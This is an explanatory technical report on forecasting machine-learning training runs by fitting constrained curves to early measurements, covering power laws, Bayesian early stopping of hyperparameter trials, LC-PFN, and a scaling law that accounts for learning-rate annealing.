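# Forecasting the rest of a training run by fitting constrained curves to its beginning

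## Learning curves, scaling curves and the constraints put on them

Learning-curve extrapolation uses measurements from early in training to forecast how a machine-learning model will perform at the end. A forecaster picks a formula with a few adjustable numbers, limits their values, fits the formula to the measurements, and reads later values off the fitted curve. Researchers use these forecasts to stop unpromising runs early and to decide which designs deserve a larger budget. The limits matter about as much as the measurements, because a handful of early points can fit curves with very different endings.

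### What a training run records

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which are set during a training run. At each step, the training program feeds the network a batch of examples, measures the error in its outputs, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict the next token. The error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. Lower is better, and zero would mean that the model had predicted every token with certainty. Researchers prefer to measure loss on a validation set, which is text kept out of training, because a model can also lower its loss on training text by memorising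 it.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. For a standard language model it is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, so a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens takes roughly 1.2 × 10^20 operations. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling, warns that this approximation may fail for models that read very long inputs.

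The learning rate affects how far each step moves the parameters, and the learning-rate schedule sets how that rate changes over the run. *Joint Flow-Matching Posteriors for Overlapping LISA Galactic Binaries* (2026), a paper on gravitational-wave signals, gives a typical schedule. The rate rises from zero over the first 2% of the run (the warmup), stays constant, and falls back to zero over the last 20% (the cooldown). The loss drops further during the cooldown. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) illustrates this with a river valley. At a high rate, the parameters travel along the valley but keep bouncing between its steep sides, and lowering the rate reduces the bouncing.

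A learning curve plots the loss or score of one run against steps, tokens or compute. The prefix is the part already observed when someone makes a forecast. A scaling curve plots final loss against model size, data or compute for a set of models, with one point per finished run. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) reserve "learning curve" for performance against training set size and call the record of a single run a training curve. They acknowledge that many researchers also call a single run's record a learning curve, as this report does. In *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, Mohr and van Rijn (2022) use "observation" learning curve for performance against training set size and "iteration" learning curve for the record of a single run. Much of the older evidence on curve shapes concerns training set size, and it carries over to single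 runs only by analogy.

Researchers can use points from the middle of a learning curve to fit a scaling curve, treating each point as the end of a shorter run. Saving a copy of the model partway (a checkpoint) takes almost no compute, while training a separate model for every budget takes a lot. But a checkpoint at the halfway mark has trained at learning rates chosen for a decay still to come, so, as *Survey of Optimizers* points out, it is not equivalent to a point in a run planned for another length. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected losses from 485 models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws. Adding mid-run checkpoints greatly improved the fits, although they call this step unprincipled. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports the same practice and a similar benefit, and gives the cost of thousands of separate runs as the reason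 for it.

A cleaner method is to branch from one long run held at a constant learning rate. The researcher copies a checkpoint, gives the copy its own short cooldown and records the loss at the end. Each branch counts as a finished run but requires extra training only for its cooldown. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) fits one curve to five such points, from 60 to 960 billion tokens, for each combination of model size and learning rate.

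### Three families of curve

Most forecasts start from the power law with a floor:

L(t) = F + A t^(−a)

Here t is the amount of training, in steps, tokens or compute. F is the floor, the loss that the curve approaches but never goes below. A is the amplitude, the height above the floor at t = 1, so its value depends on the unit of t. The exponent a sets how fast the gap to the floor closes. Ten times as much training multiplies the gap by 10^(−a). Zhao and Ren (2026) point out in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that halving the gap takes 2^(1/a) times as much training, which is four times as much when a is 0.5 and about a thousand times as much when a is 0.1. They add that error typically starts on a plateau, where the model does little better than guess, and ends on another close to the floor, and that a single exponent describes only the stretch between the two.

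The formula serves for both kinds of curve, but the floor changes its meaning. The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, which Li and colleagues set out, has one term for model size and one for data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The parameter count N is fixed within a run, so the term A/N^α is constant and becomes part of the loss floor. A small model's loss therefore levels off above E, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

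The practice goes back to the early 1990s. At AT&T Bell Laboratories, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, wanted to avoid training poor classifiers on a whole database. They modelled the error on new examples as a + b/l^α, with l the number of training examples, and the error on the training examples as a − b/l^α. The two curves share a limit and an exponent, so the errors sum to 2a, and their difference is a straight line on logarithmic axes that yields b and α. They applied the method to a new network for reading handwritten digits. From three measurements on part of the data, they forecast that with all 60,000 digits its error would be less than half that of the older network. The full training took three weeks, and its result agreed well with the forecast. Their points came from separate trainings on data sets of different sizes, so this was a scaling curve in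 today's terms. According to Mohr and van Rijn, John and Langley proposed the same three-parameter formula, apparently independently. Frey and Fisher (1999), in *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, used power laws to estimate how much data a decision tree would need for an acceptable error rate.

The exponential is the main rival:

L(t) = F + A e^(−kt)

F is again the floor, A is the gap at t = 0, and k is the rate. An exponential removes the same fraction of the remaining gap with each equal addition of training, while a power law does so only each time training is multiplied by the same factor, so the exponential flattens much sooner. The evidence for choosing between them is mixed. Viering and Loog describe a study of decision trees on 121 data sets in which some simple formula fitted well in 86 cases; the exponential had the lowest error in 64 of those and the power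 law with a floor in 13. But that study measured error only on the points used for the fit. Gu and colleagues tested extrapolation and found the power law with a floor best overall, and the largest study in the review found it good but not clearly better than formulas with four parameters. Mohr and van Rijn stress that the family that fits the observed points best need not be the one that predicts best.

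Scores such as the share of problems solved go up where losses go down, and they cannot pass 100%. For these forecasters often use a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R0 + (Rmax − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^b)

R0 is the score at the start, Rmax is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the score has made half its total gain, and b is the steepness of the rise. The curve is an S when plotted against log C. The formula can be rearranged into the Morgan-Mercer-Flodin curve, which is listed in Viering and Loog's table of families. Its best-known current use is in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

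In this family, the gap to the ceiling shrinks like a power law with exponent b when C is far above Cmid. When C is far below Cmid, the score is close to R0 + (Rmax − R0)(C/Cmid)^b, which depends on the ceiling and the midpoint only through the ratio (Rmax − R0)/Cmid^b. Doubling the total gain, Rmax − R0, and multiplying Cmid by 2^(1/b) leaves this expression unchanged. If the prefix ends in this region, a fit therefore cannot distinguish a high ceiling reached late from a low one reached early.

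### What the constraints rule out

Choosing a family already excludes most possible futures. Forecasters usually exclude more.

The mildest constraints restrict the signs and bounds of the curve's parameters. A loss cannot be negative, so its floor cannot be either, and a positive amplitude and exponent make the curve fall. Choshen and colleagues keep the floor and the amplitudes positive by writing them as powers of e. The floor also has an upper bound, which *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) sets at the lowest loss already achieved on the same evaluation data. For a score, the corresponding constraint keeps the ceiling at or below 100%.

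Monotonicity, the requirement that a loss curve never rise, rules out a forecast in which more training makes the model worse. Mohr and van Rijn report that most curves are monotone, with the exceptions found mainly in deep learning. The requirement can still bias forecasts. In *An imputation method for estimating the learning curve in classification problems*, Laber, Shedden and Yang (2018) fitted power laws to noisy error rates from small training sets. The constraint flattened the curve when noise made the errors seem to rise, but did not limit it when noise made them seem to fall steeply. As a result, averaged over many training sets, the forecasts were too optimistic.

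Requiring a finite limit rules out formulas such as L = c − d log t, which fall by the same amount each time t doubles and eventually drop below zero. Such a curve can appear to fit very well over a short range, but Viering and Loog call it suspect for any bounded measure because its error must become arbitrarily large over a long enough range.

A stronger constraint takes part of the curve's shape from other runs. For example, the forecaster can fix the exponent at a value from earlier models and fit only the remaining parameters to the new data. This rules out any rate of improvement that the earlier models did not have, so the forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the new run resembles the earlier ones. Choshen and colleagues took the two parameters for model size from published work on other models. They then predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from checkpoints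 of a 1-billion-parameter one with an error under 1%, but predicting the 175-billion-parameter OPT model from an 8.7-billion-parameter one gave an error of 37%.

Finally, a curve can take the learning-rate schedule as an input, so that its slope depends on the learning rate still to come. Two runs with the same prefix but different cooldowns then get different forecasts. Including the schedule also prevents a mistake that *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions, which is to take a flat loss during warmup as proof that training has converged.

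### Fitting, and why the first points go

The usual method of fitting is least squares. For each reading L_i at time t_i, take the difference between the reading and the curve, square it, and add up the squares:

Σ (L_i − F − A t_i^(−a))²

The best fit is the set of values F, A and a that makes this sum smallest. Because the exponent enters nonlinearly, there is generally no direct formula for these values, and a program has to search for them from one or more starting guesses. Squaring gives large misses great weight, so a miss of 0.2 counts a hundred times as much as a miss of 0.02. Work on scaling curves therefore tends to use the Huber loss on logarithms, which squares small misses and counts large ones only in proportion to their size. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) identifies this as the most common choice.

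That weighting is one reason to drop very early points. In the first steps the loss falls steeply from the level of guessing, which the power law does not describe. The misses there are large, so the search will change the exponent to reduce them and fit the later points, which matter for the forecast, less well. Warmup adds to the problem because the learning rate is also changing. Choshen and colleagues found that they could often predict final loss accurately as long as they discarded about the first 10% of checkpoints. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026), which compares warmups of different lengths, uses only checkpoints from after the longest warmup has ended. Dropping early points shortens the prefix, however, which makes the estimate of the exponent less certain.

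### Three readings and a floor

A small invented case shows how weak that hold can be. Suppose that a run has a loss of 3.00 after 1 billion tokens, 2.50 after 4 billion and 2.25 after 16 billion. Each reading comes at four times the tokens of the one before, and under a power law each fourfold increase shrinks the gap to the floor by the same factor. So (L2 − F)/(L1 − F) equals (L3 − F)/(L2 − F), and solving for F gives

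F = (L1 L3 − L2²) / (L1 + L3 − 2 L2) = (6.75 − 6.25) / (5.25 − 5.00) = 2.00

The gaps are 1.00, 0.50 and 0.25. They halve with every fourfold increase in tokens, so the exponent is 0.5 and the forecast at 64 billion tokens is 2.125. Noise in the log could easily shift the middle reading by 0.01 in either direction.

| Middle reading | Floor | Exponent | Forecast at 64 billion | Forecast at 256 billion |
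|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.51 | 1.96 | 0.46 | 2.112 | 2.039 |
| 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.125 | 2.063 |
| 2.49 | 2.04 | 0.54 | 2.137 | 2.084 |

A higher middle reading gives a lower forecast because less of the fall came early and more of it late, so the curve has further to go. Between 1 and 16 billion tokens, the outer two curves stay within about 0.01 of the middle one, since slower decay toward a lower floor looks almost the same there as faster decay toward a higher floor. Beyond the prefix, the outer two are 0.025 apart at 64 billion tokens, 0.045 at 256 billion and 0.08 in the limit. With a middle reading of 2.60, the formula would put the floor at −0.20, which the sign constraint forbids.

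The choice of curve family affects the forecast more than the noise does. An exponential with a floor of about 2.247 also passes exactly through 3.00, 2.50 and 2.25, and it forecasts almost no improvement after 16 billion tokens. Three readings are not enough to choose between this exponential and a power law that falls to 2.063.

Real scaling data have the same weakness. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares independent scaling curves, each from 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agree near the data, but their floors vary widely. Mlodozeniec and Frei searched four published sets of scaling runs for laws that fit at least as well as the one the standard procedure finds. At 300 times the largest training compute, the most extreme laws in each set differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Some of that spread comes from imperfect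 searching, which a better algorithm can remove. But in a synthetic case, two laws whose fitting error was within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 74.6.

Leaving the floor out of the fit does not help. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that doing so for six of the Pythia language models changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two. It works better to fit the differences between pairs of losses, where the floor cancels, and estimate the floor afterwards, as *Skaling* (2026) does. For the Hoffmann law, this cut the error of distant forecasts from 2.46% to 0.79% on one data set and from 5.17% to 3.67% on another.

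The other remedy is to fix the exponent at a value taken from elsewhere and fit only the floor and amplitude. In the example, with the exponent fixed at 0.5 and the other two parameters fitted by least squares, the same errors of 0.01 in the middle reading move the forecast at 256 billion tokens only between 2.058 and 2.067. However, a wrong exponent is hard to detect from the readings. With the exponent fixed at 0.4, the fitted curve is within 0.016 of each of the three original readings, but its forecast at 256 billion tokens is 1.99.

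## Stopping training trials early with mixtures of parametric curves

Before training starts, someone has to choose a network's hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate, the number of layers and the number of examples in a batch. The usual way is to train the network many times with different settings and keep the best result. Most of these trials are mediocre. In the early 2010s, search programs could already pick the settings to try next, but they trained every network to the end, while a person watching the learning curves would have stopped the bad ones early.

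Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015), in *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, automated that habit. Their program forecasts a trial's final accuracy from the beginning of its learning curve and stops the trial if it has little chance of beating the best one so far. This is easier than forecasting the curve exactly. If a trial is heading for 60% and the best so far reached 92%, a ten-point error in the forecast doesn't change the decision to stop.

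### Adding eleven families together

Accuracy here means the share of validation images that the network classifies correctly. Domhan and colleagues collected 11 curve families that typically rise and level off, including power laws with a ceiling and the Morgan-Mercer-Flodin curve, and found that none of them described every learning curve. One way to combine them is Bayesian model averaging, which divides probability among the families according to how well each explains the prefix. An earlier workshop version, Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2014), reports that in practice this often settled on a single imperfect family with too much confidence, and so adds the families together instead. The 2015 model does the same:

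y_t = w_1 f_1(t) + w_2 f_2(t) + … + w_11 f_11(t) + ε

Here y_t is the accuracy measured at time t, f_k is a curve from family k with its own parameters, and w_k is that curve's weight. The last term, ε, is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and represents the jitter between readings.

The 11 formulas have 36 parameters, so with the weights and σ there are 48 unknown numbers. For convolutional image networks, the program measured accuracy twice per epoch (one pass through the training data) and made its first forecast after 30 epochs, from 60 readings. The Weibull and Janoschek formulas even describe the same set of curves, with differently defined parameters. Many combinations of the 48 numbers therefore fit a prefix about equally well but diverge after it, so a forecast from the single best fit would be unreliable.

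So the method keeps many fits. It begins with a prior, which weights all possible parameter values before any readings come in. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the readings under each set of values gives the posterior, which gives more weight to curves that pass close to the prefix. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) then draws samples from the posterior. The program starts from the best fit of each curve family, with the families weighted equally, and keeps proposing changes to the 48 numbers. It accepts or rejects each change so that, in the long run, it visits sets of values in proportion to their posterior probability.

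The prior requires every weight to be positive and the curve to be higher at the forecast point than at the first step. Without these requirements, the samples included curves that rose through the prefix and then fell. The second requirement compares only two points, so the curve can still dip between them. Apart from these constraints the prior is flat, so it treats all values of each parameter as equally likely, however large.

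### The stopping rule

Each sampled curve gives a final accuracy and a noise level, and hence a chance that the last reading will reach the record. The program averages these chances over S samples:

P(y_m ≥ ŷ) ≈ (1/S) Σ_s [1 − Φ((ŷ − f_s(m)) / σ_s)]

In this formula, m is the last step, ŷ is the best accuracy any trial has reached, f_s and σ_s are the curve and noise level of sample s, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. If the average is above 5%, training continues until the next check, 30 epochs later. Otherwise, the program stops the trial and gives the search the forecast error in place of the real one. The sampling runs on the CPU while the GPU keeps training the network, so training does not have to wait.

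Suppose the samples form a roughly normal forecast with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and the record is 0.92. The record is two standard deviations above the mean, so the trial has about a 2.3% chance of beating it. That is below the 5% threshold, so the trial stops. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the chance would be about 16% and the trial would continue. The decision changes at a standard deviation of about 0.012. If the forecast's standard deviation is too small, the rule will therefore stop trials that it should have kept, even if the mean is right. Even when the probabilities are correct, up to one in 20 stopped trials would have beaten the record at the time.

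Wistuba and Pedapati (2019), in *Inductive Transfer for Neural Architecture Optimization*, restate the rule as a short algorithm that never stops a trial already above the best result so far. They also note that the 2015 method does not need to learn from earlier runs, but requires a longer initial part of the learning curve.

### What it saved

Domhan and colleagues tested the rule on three standard sets of small images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour photographs in 10 and 100 categories. Two search programs, SMAC and TPE, chose the settings, each using a statistical model of the earlier trials.

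| Networks and images | Trials per search | Effect of stopping early |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 100 | Average search time fell from 40 to 18 hours |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 500 | Reached 1% error in about 60% of the time |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 150 | Reached the same error at least twice as fast |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 150 | Reached the same error almost twice as fast |
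| Large convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 8 days instead of an estimated 20 or more |

Searches with early stopping found networks as good as those found without it. On CIFAR-10, the best small convolutional network had a test error of 17.20% with early stopping and 17.47% without. The best large network reached 8.81%, slightly better than any published result on CIFAR-10 that didn't add artificially altered images to the training data.

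The result for the large networks has the weakest support of the five, because it comes from one search on four graphics processors and nobody ran the full-length version. The small convolutional networks trained for at most 100 epochs, so a first check after 30 epochs could save at most 70% of a trial. The large networks trained for up to 800 epochs, so the first check came before 4% of a full run was over.

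Forecasting from more data could save more time. Wistuba and Pedapati trained 400 network designs on each of five image collections, then forecast trials on each collection using the curves from the other four. They report a speed-up of more than 16 times, but the method requires networks that have already been trained on other collections.

### Pausing instead of stopping

The 2015 rule stops trials permanently, so a wrong forecast can end the trial that would have produced the best network in the search. *Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (Swersky, Snoek and Adams, 2014) had already described a program that pauses trials instead and can resume them later.

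Their forecasts use two linked Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole functions. One describes how final loss depends on the hyperparameters, so that a half-trained network also informs the forecasts for similar settings, including settings that nobody has tried. The other describes how each learning curve approaches its own final loss. It rests on the assumption that training loss decays roughly exponentially. Swersky and colleagues did not commit themselves to a single rate of decay, though. They mixed all rates λ, weighted by a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, which gives the following covariance between a curve's distances from its final value at times t and t′:

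k(t, t′) = ∫ e^(−λt) e^(−λt′) ψ(λ) dλ = (β / (t + t′ + β))^α

The function ψ is the density of the gamma distribution. Setting t′ = t gives the variance at time t, so the typical distance from the final value is proportional to (β / (2t + β))^(α/2). For large t this is a power law, which falls more slowly than any single exponential. The model is therefore more flexible than "exponential decay" suggests, but changes still shrink over time, and a late surge or a deep dip is very unlikely.

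After every new reading, the program picks the 10 paused trials and 3 new ones with the largest expected improvement on the best loss. It then simulates a few possible next readings for each candidate, works out how much they would reduce the uncertainty about which candidate will end up best, and trains the one that would reduce it most. It doesn't choose by expected improvement alone at this step because that would always favour new trials over old ones.

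Swersky and colleagues compared freeze-thaw with a strong Bayesian search that treated the number of epochs as one more hyperparameter. They tuned a simple classifier of handwritten digits, a topic model of 250,000 Wikipedia documents, and a model that predicts film ratings. Over five searches each, freeze-thaw reached lower losses for the same total training on all three. Its lead was largest on the topic model, where they suspected the curve's shape was easy to predict from a few epochs.

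None of the three models was a deep neural network. Domhan and colleagues wrote, citing a personal communication with Swersky and colleagues, that freeze-thaw did not yet work well on deep networks, possibly because it allows only one type of curve. *Bayesian Optimization for Iterative Learning* (2019) illustrates how the method's decay assumption can fail in reinforcement learning. When the reward drops during a run, the decay model predicts a low final score and the program halts the run. Rewards drop at some point in most such runs, so the program would halt good settings along with bad ones and never finish any. This is an illustration, not a measured failure rate. Swersky and colleagues had suggested trying more flexible priors where the decay assumption does not hold.

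### A network trained on simulated curves

MCMC made the 2015 method slow. Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that the method's flat prior also puts almost all of its probability on impossible curves, such as those with an accuracy below 0 or above 1. If a curve's ceiling can be any number with equal weight, the range from 0 to 1 receives a vanishing share of the probability. Readings rule out most of the impossible curves, but after a short prefix some that remain can still leave the permitted range later. Because the flat prior has no limits, a program also cannot draw random curves from it, and the method that Adriaensen and colleagues proposed needed millions of them.

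They kept the weighted sum and the Gaussian noise but cut the 11 families to three:

| Family | Formula | Limits on the level it approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | c − a t^(−α) | c between 0 and 1.25 |
| Janoschek | α − (α − β) e^(−κ t^δ) | α between 0 and 1 |
| Inverse logarithm | c − a / log(t + 1) | c between 0 and 1 |

The weights lie between 0 and 1, and the typical noise has a standard deviation of about 0.018. The prior excludes any curve that leaves the range from 0 to 1 or ends no higher than it began. Adding more curve families did not significantly improve the predictions and made MCMC slower and less stable.

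With a prior that can generate curves, a network can learn to forecast them. Adriaensen and colleagues call theirs LC-PFN, for learning-curve prior-data fitted network. It is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, though with only 26 million parameters in its largest version. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a curve of 100 steps from the prior, including its noise.
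2. Cut it at a random point and show the network only the readings before the cut.
3. Have the network spread probability over 1,000 bins of possible values for each later step.
4. Adjust the network to put more probability on the bins that contain the true values.

The exact Bayesian forecast for that prior is, on average, the best possible answer in step 3, so training pushes the network towards the distribution that MCMC approximates by sampling. Training the largest version on 10 million simulated curves took about eight hours on one graphics processor. Once trained, the network can forecast from a new prefix without any fitting, and it produces the forecast and its uncertainty in about 0.05 seconds.

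Adriaensen and colleagues first compared LC-PFN with MCMC on 10,000 simulated curves, giving both methods the same prior. They scored each forecast by the average log probability density it gave to the true later values. With a tenth of the curve visible, LC-PFN scored 1.76 and the best version of MCMC 1.64, so LC-PFN put roughly an eighth more density on a typical true value. With 80% visible, the scores were close, at 2.52 and 2.49. The best MCMC took 103 seconds per forecast. A smaller network that also beat it on this test took 0.006 seconds, hence the claimed speed-up of more than 10,000 times. MCMC might well catch up given enough time, but Adriaensen and colleagues estimate that it would need several hours per forecast.

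Simulated curves from its own prior are the easiest test LC-PFN could have. The harder one used 20,000 real curves, 5,000 from each of four public collections:

- LCBench, with small networks trained on tables of data
- NAS-Bench-201, with convolutional networks trained on images
- Taskset, with recurrent networks trained on film reviews
- PD1, with transformers trained on text and protein sequences

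Some of these curves record losses, which have no upper limit, so the method maps them to a scale from 0 to 1 before forecasting and then converts the forecasts back. Adriaensen and colleagues ranked the methods on each curve and averaged the ranks. LC-PFN ranked ahead of MCMC with the same prior on three collections and about level with it on LCBench. These ranks do not measure the size of the errors. For Taskset, the main comparison includes only curves from the best tenth of the runs on each task. MCMC did better on the rest, many of which barely improved or diverged.

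### Speed-ups on 45 of 53 tasks

To test LC-PFN in practice, Adriaensen and colleagues used it in the 2015 stopping rule, keeping the 5% threshold but applying the rule after every epoch. They ran searches on 53 tasks, with 40 random orderings of the trials per task, and gave each search enough epochs for 20 full runs. They compared this method with training every network to the end and with the common practice of stopping a trial that has not improved for a set number of epochs.

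LC-PFN matched the final result of the full-length search 2 to 6 times faster on 45 of the 53 tasks: all 3 from PD1, all 12 from Taskset and 30 of the 35 from LCBench. On the other 5 LCBench tasks, the speedup was a factor of 1 to 2. Forecasting took at most a minute per search. This is stronger evidence than the original experiments gave, because it covers more types of network and the full-length results were available for every trial.

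### Shapes outside the prior

Both the rule and stopping after a set number of epochs without improvement failed on the remaining 3 tasks, all from NAS-Bench-201. Adriaensen and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the curves, which have an inflection point (where a curve changes the direction in which it bends) and are unlike any in the prior.

A posterior is the prior multiplied by the probability of the readings, so a curve with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the readings are. A shape with a very low prior probability is still likely to be improbable after a short prefix. The Janoschek formula can produce an inflection point when δ is above 1, but with typical values of κ and δ, that point falls within the first few of the 100 steps. The prior therefore gives almost no probability to a curve that flattens and then speeds up again halfway through.

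An invented trial of 200 epochs reaches an accuracy of 0.60 after 10 epochs, 0.70 after 20 and 0.75 after 40. The power law through these points is 0.80 − 2/t, which forecasts 0.79 at the end. If the record is 0.90, the rule stops the trial even with a generous standard deviation of 0.03. But suppose accuracy would have risen faster in the last quarter and finished at 0.92. Waiting longer on the flat stretch would not have prevented the mistake, because each further reading there would fit the power law and reduce the uncertainty of the wrong forecast.

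Two results from Adriaensen and colleagues fit this account. MCMC with the original 2015 prior, which is looser and has 11 families, gave the best forecasts of all on NAS-Bench-201 when the prefix was short, though it was clearly worse on the other three collections. Requiring 99.9% certainty before stopping, instead of 95%, nearly removed the damage on NAS-Bench-201 but made the speed-ups elsewhere smaller. A stricter threshold helps by delaying the decision, without correcting the forecast.

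The prior can also make the rule work badly on tasks that are too easy. If many settings come close to perfect accuracy, the best accuracy so far soon reaches a level that few simulated curves reach, and LC-PFN would stop new trials almost as soon as they began. Adriaensen and colleagues avoided this by waiting for at least two readings before stopping a trial.

The 2015 and 2023 priors both rule out curves that end below their starting point. For early stopping, this matters much less than failing to predict a late rise, which can make the rule stop the trial that would have produced the best network in the search. A trial that gets worse will usually have a forecast below the best result so far anyway, so the rule either stops it for the wrong reason or lets it waste some compute.

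Cazacu's bachelor's thesis, *Extrapolating Learning Curves* (2025), found a mismatch of this kind in curves of accuracy against training set size from 265 classification tasks. She retrained a small LC-PFN on part of these real curves and compared it with least-squares fits of three four-parameter formulas. The fitted power law and Morgan-Mercer-Flodin curve consistently beat the network, even on curves used to train it, although the network came second in several tests where half of the curve or less was visible. She attributes the result to differences between the network's training curves and the variety of real ones. Curves against training time may behave differently. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao and colleagues tested curve fitters on real training runs and also asked language models for forecasts. On the loss curves of language models, LC-PFN was still the best curve fitter,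 close behind the strongest of the language models.

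## Predicting pretraining loss when the learning rate changes during the run

Rough forecasts can be good enough for stopping bad trials early. Forecasts for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, must be more precise because the designs researchers compare may differ by only a few percent in final loss. At that precision, the learning-rate schedule matters. Many runs use the warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, which holds the rate constant and lowers it only near the end. Others lower it gradually from the start, along half a cosine wave.

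Suppose a run will take 20,000 steps, with a learning-rate cooldown over the last 4,000. Its loss at step 10,000 is higher than the final loss of a 10,000-step run would be, because the shorter run would already have had its cooldown. A power law fitted to the constant-rate prefix extends the curve as if the learning rate would never fall, so its forecast of the final loss is too high.

The size of the mistake varies from run to run. *Mousse* (2026) measures how much the loss drops during the cooldown under four optimizers (the rules that turn measured errors into parameter updates) and finds that, with all four, the drop was larger for higher peak learning rates and for larger models. A run with a high peak learning rate therefore looks worse before the cooldown than it will turn out to be, and a stopping rule that ignores the schedule could end the better of two runs. Someone who uses a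 language model as the forecaster can mention the cooldown in the prompt, but a formula needs the schedule as an input.

### The annealing law

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, built such a formula from the constant-rate case. Every step of a constant-rate run is also the end of a shorter constant-rate run, so the usual power law for finished runs should hold along the whole curve:

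L(s) = L0 + A s^(−α)

Here s is the step and L0 is the floor. Tissue and colleagues then made two changes. When the rate falls, each step moves the parameters less, so counting steps overstates progress. They replaced s with the sum of the learning rates so far, which is the area under the learning-rate curve:

S1 = η_1 + η_2 + … + η_s

The other change accounts for the extra drop in loss during annealing, another word for lowering the rate. The simplest choice would be a term proportional to how far the rate has fallen, since loss curves and learning-rate curves had similar shapes. But the loss lagged behind. When Tissue and colleagues lowered the rate over 100 to 2,000 steps and then raised it again, the loss kept falling for a while after the rate had turned upward. They therefore gave each reduction an effect that builds up over later steps:

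m_i = λ m_(i−1) + (η_(i−1) − η_i)

S2 = m_1 + m_2 + … + m_s

L(s) = L0 + A S1^(−α) − C S2

A single reduction of size Δ in the learning rate adds Δ to S2 at that step, λΔ at the next, λ²Δ at the one after, and so on. After n steps it has added Δ(1 − λ^n)/(1 − λ). Tissue and colleagues set λ by hand to 0.999 in all their experiments, so a reduction eventually adds 1,000Δ, with 63% of that added within 1,000 steps. If the learning rate rises, the increments are negative and the predicted loss goes up. Tissue and colleagues did not find the cause of the lag. They suspected the optimizer's running averages, but changing the length of one of them had almost no effect.

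The law adds only one fitted parameter, the coefficient C, to the plain power law. A prefix with a constant learning rate can't determine C because S2 is zero throughout, so the forecaster has to get C from a run in which the rate falls.

### Six steps, then 20,000

In a six-step example run, the learning rate stays at its peak of 1 for four steps, then falls to 0.5 on the fifth and 0 on the sixth. Setting λ to 0.5 keeps the arithmetic easy.

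| Step | Rate | Reduction | m | S1 so far | S2 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 1.25 |

Without the cooldown, S1 would be 6 and S2 would be 0, so the cooldown lowers S1 by 1.5 and raises S2 by 1.25. Whether that reduces the loss depends on the length of the run, because each unit of S2 reduces the loss by C, while each additional unit of S1 reduces it by less than the one before. Tissue and colleagues observed the matching pattern in real runs, where a constant rate can end with a lower loss than a cosine schedule if the run is short but ends with a higher loss if the run is long.

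For a model with 594 million parameters and a peak rate of 0.0002, their fit gave

L = 2.628 + 0.429 S1^(−0.550) − 0.411 S2

The next table applies this equation, with λ at 0.999, to two invented runs of 20,000 steps.

| | Constant rate | Linear cooldown to zero over the last 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| S2 | 0 | 0.151 |
| A S1^(−α) | 0.200 | 0.212 |
| C S2 | 0 | 0.062 |
| Final loss | 2.828 | 2.778 |

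The two runs are identical up to step 16,000, where the loss is 2.854. A power law fitted to those steps forecasts a loss of 2.828 for both, but the run with the cooldown reaches 2.778, which is 0.05 lower. At a constant learning rate, reaching 2.778 would take about 34,000 steps.

### Forecasts from two short runs

Tissue and colleagues fitted the equation for the 594-million-parameter model to two runs of 20,000 steps, one with a constant rate and one with a cosine schedule. They then forecast the full loss curves of 60,000-step runs under schedules not used in the fit. One was a cyclic schedule that repeatedly raises the rate again, which neither fitted run did after warmup. The mean error was about 0.2%, or 0.006 at a loss of 2.8, which is small compared with the cooldown effect of 0.05 in the example. The error was about the same for a smaller model and for a mixture-of-experts model,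 which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

Their longest forecast was for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. They used constant and cosine runs of 30,000 steps to forecast a WSD run of 350,000 steps, nearly 12 times as long. The forecast followed the real curve through the cooldown, though they show this only in a plot. They also fitted the law to published curves for BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, and for a small OLMo model. Those fits used the complete curves, so they are weaker evidence that the law can forecast.

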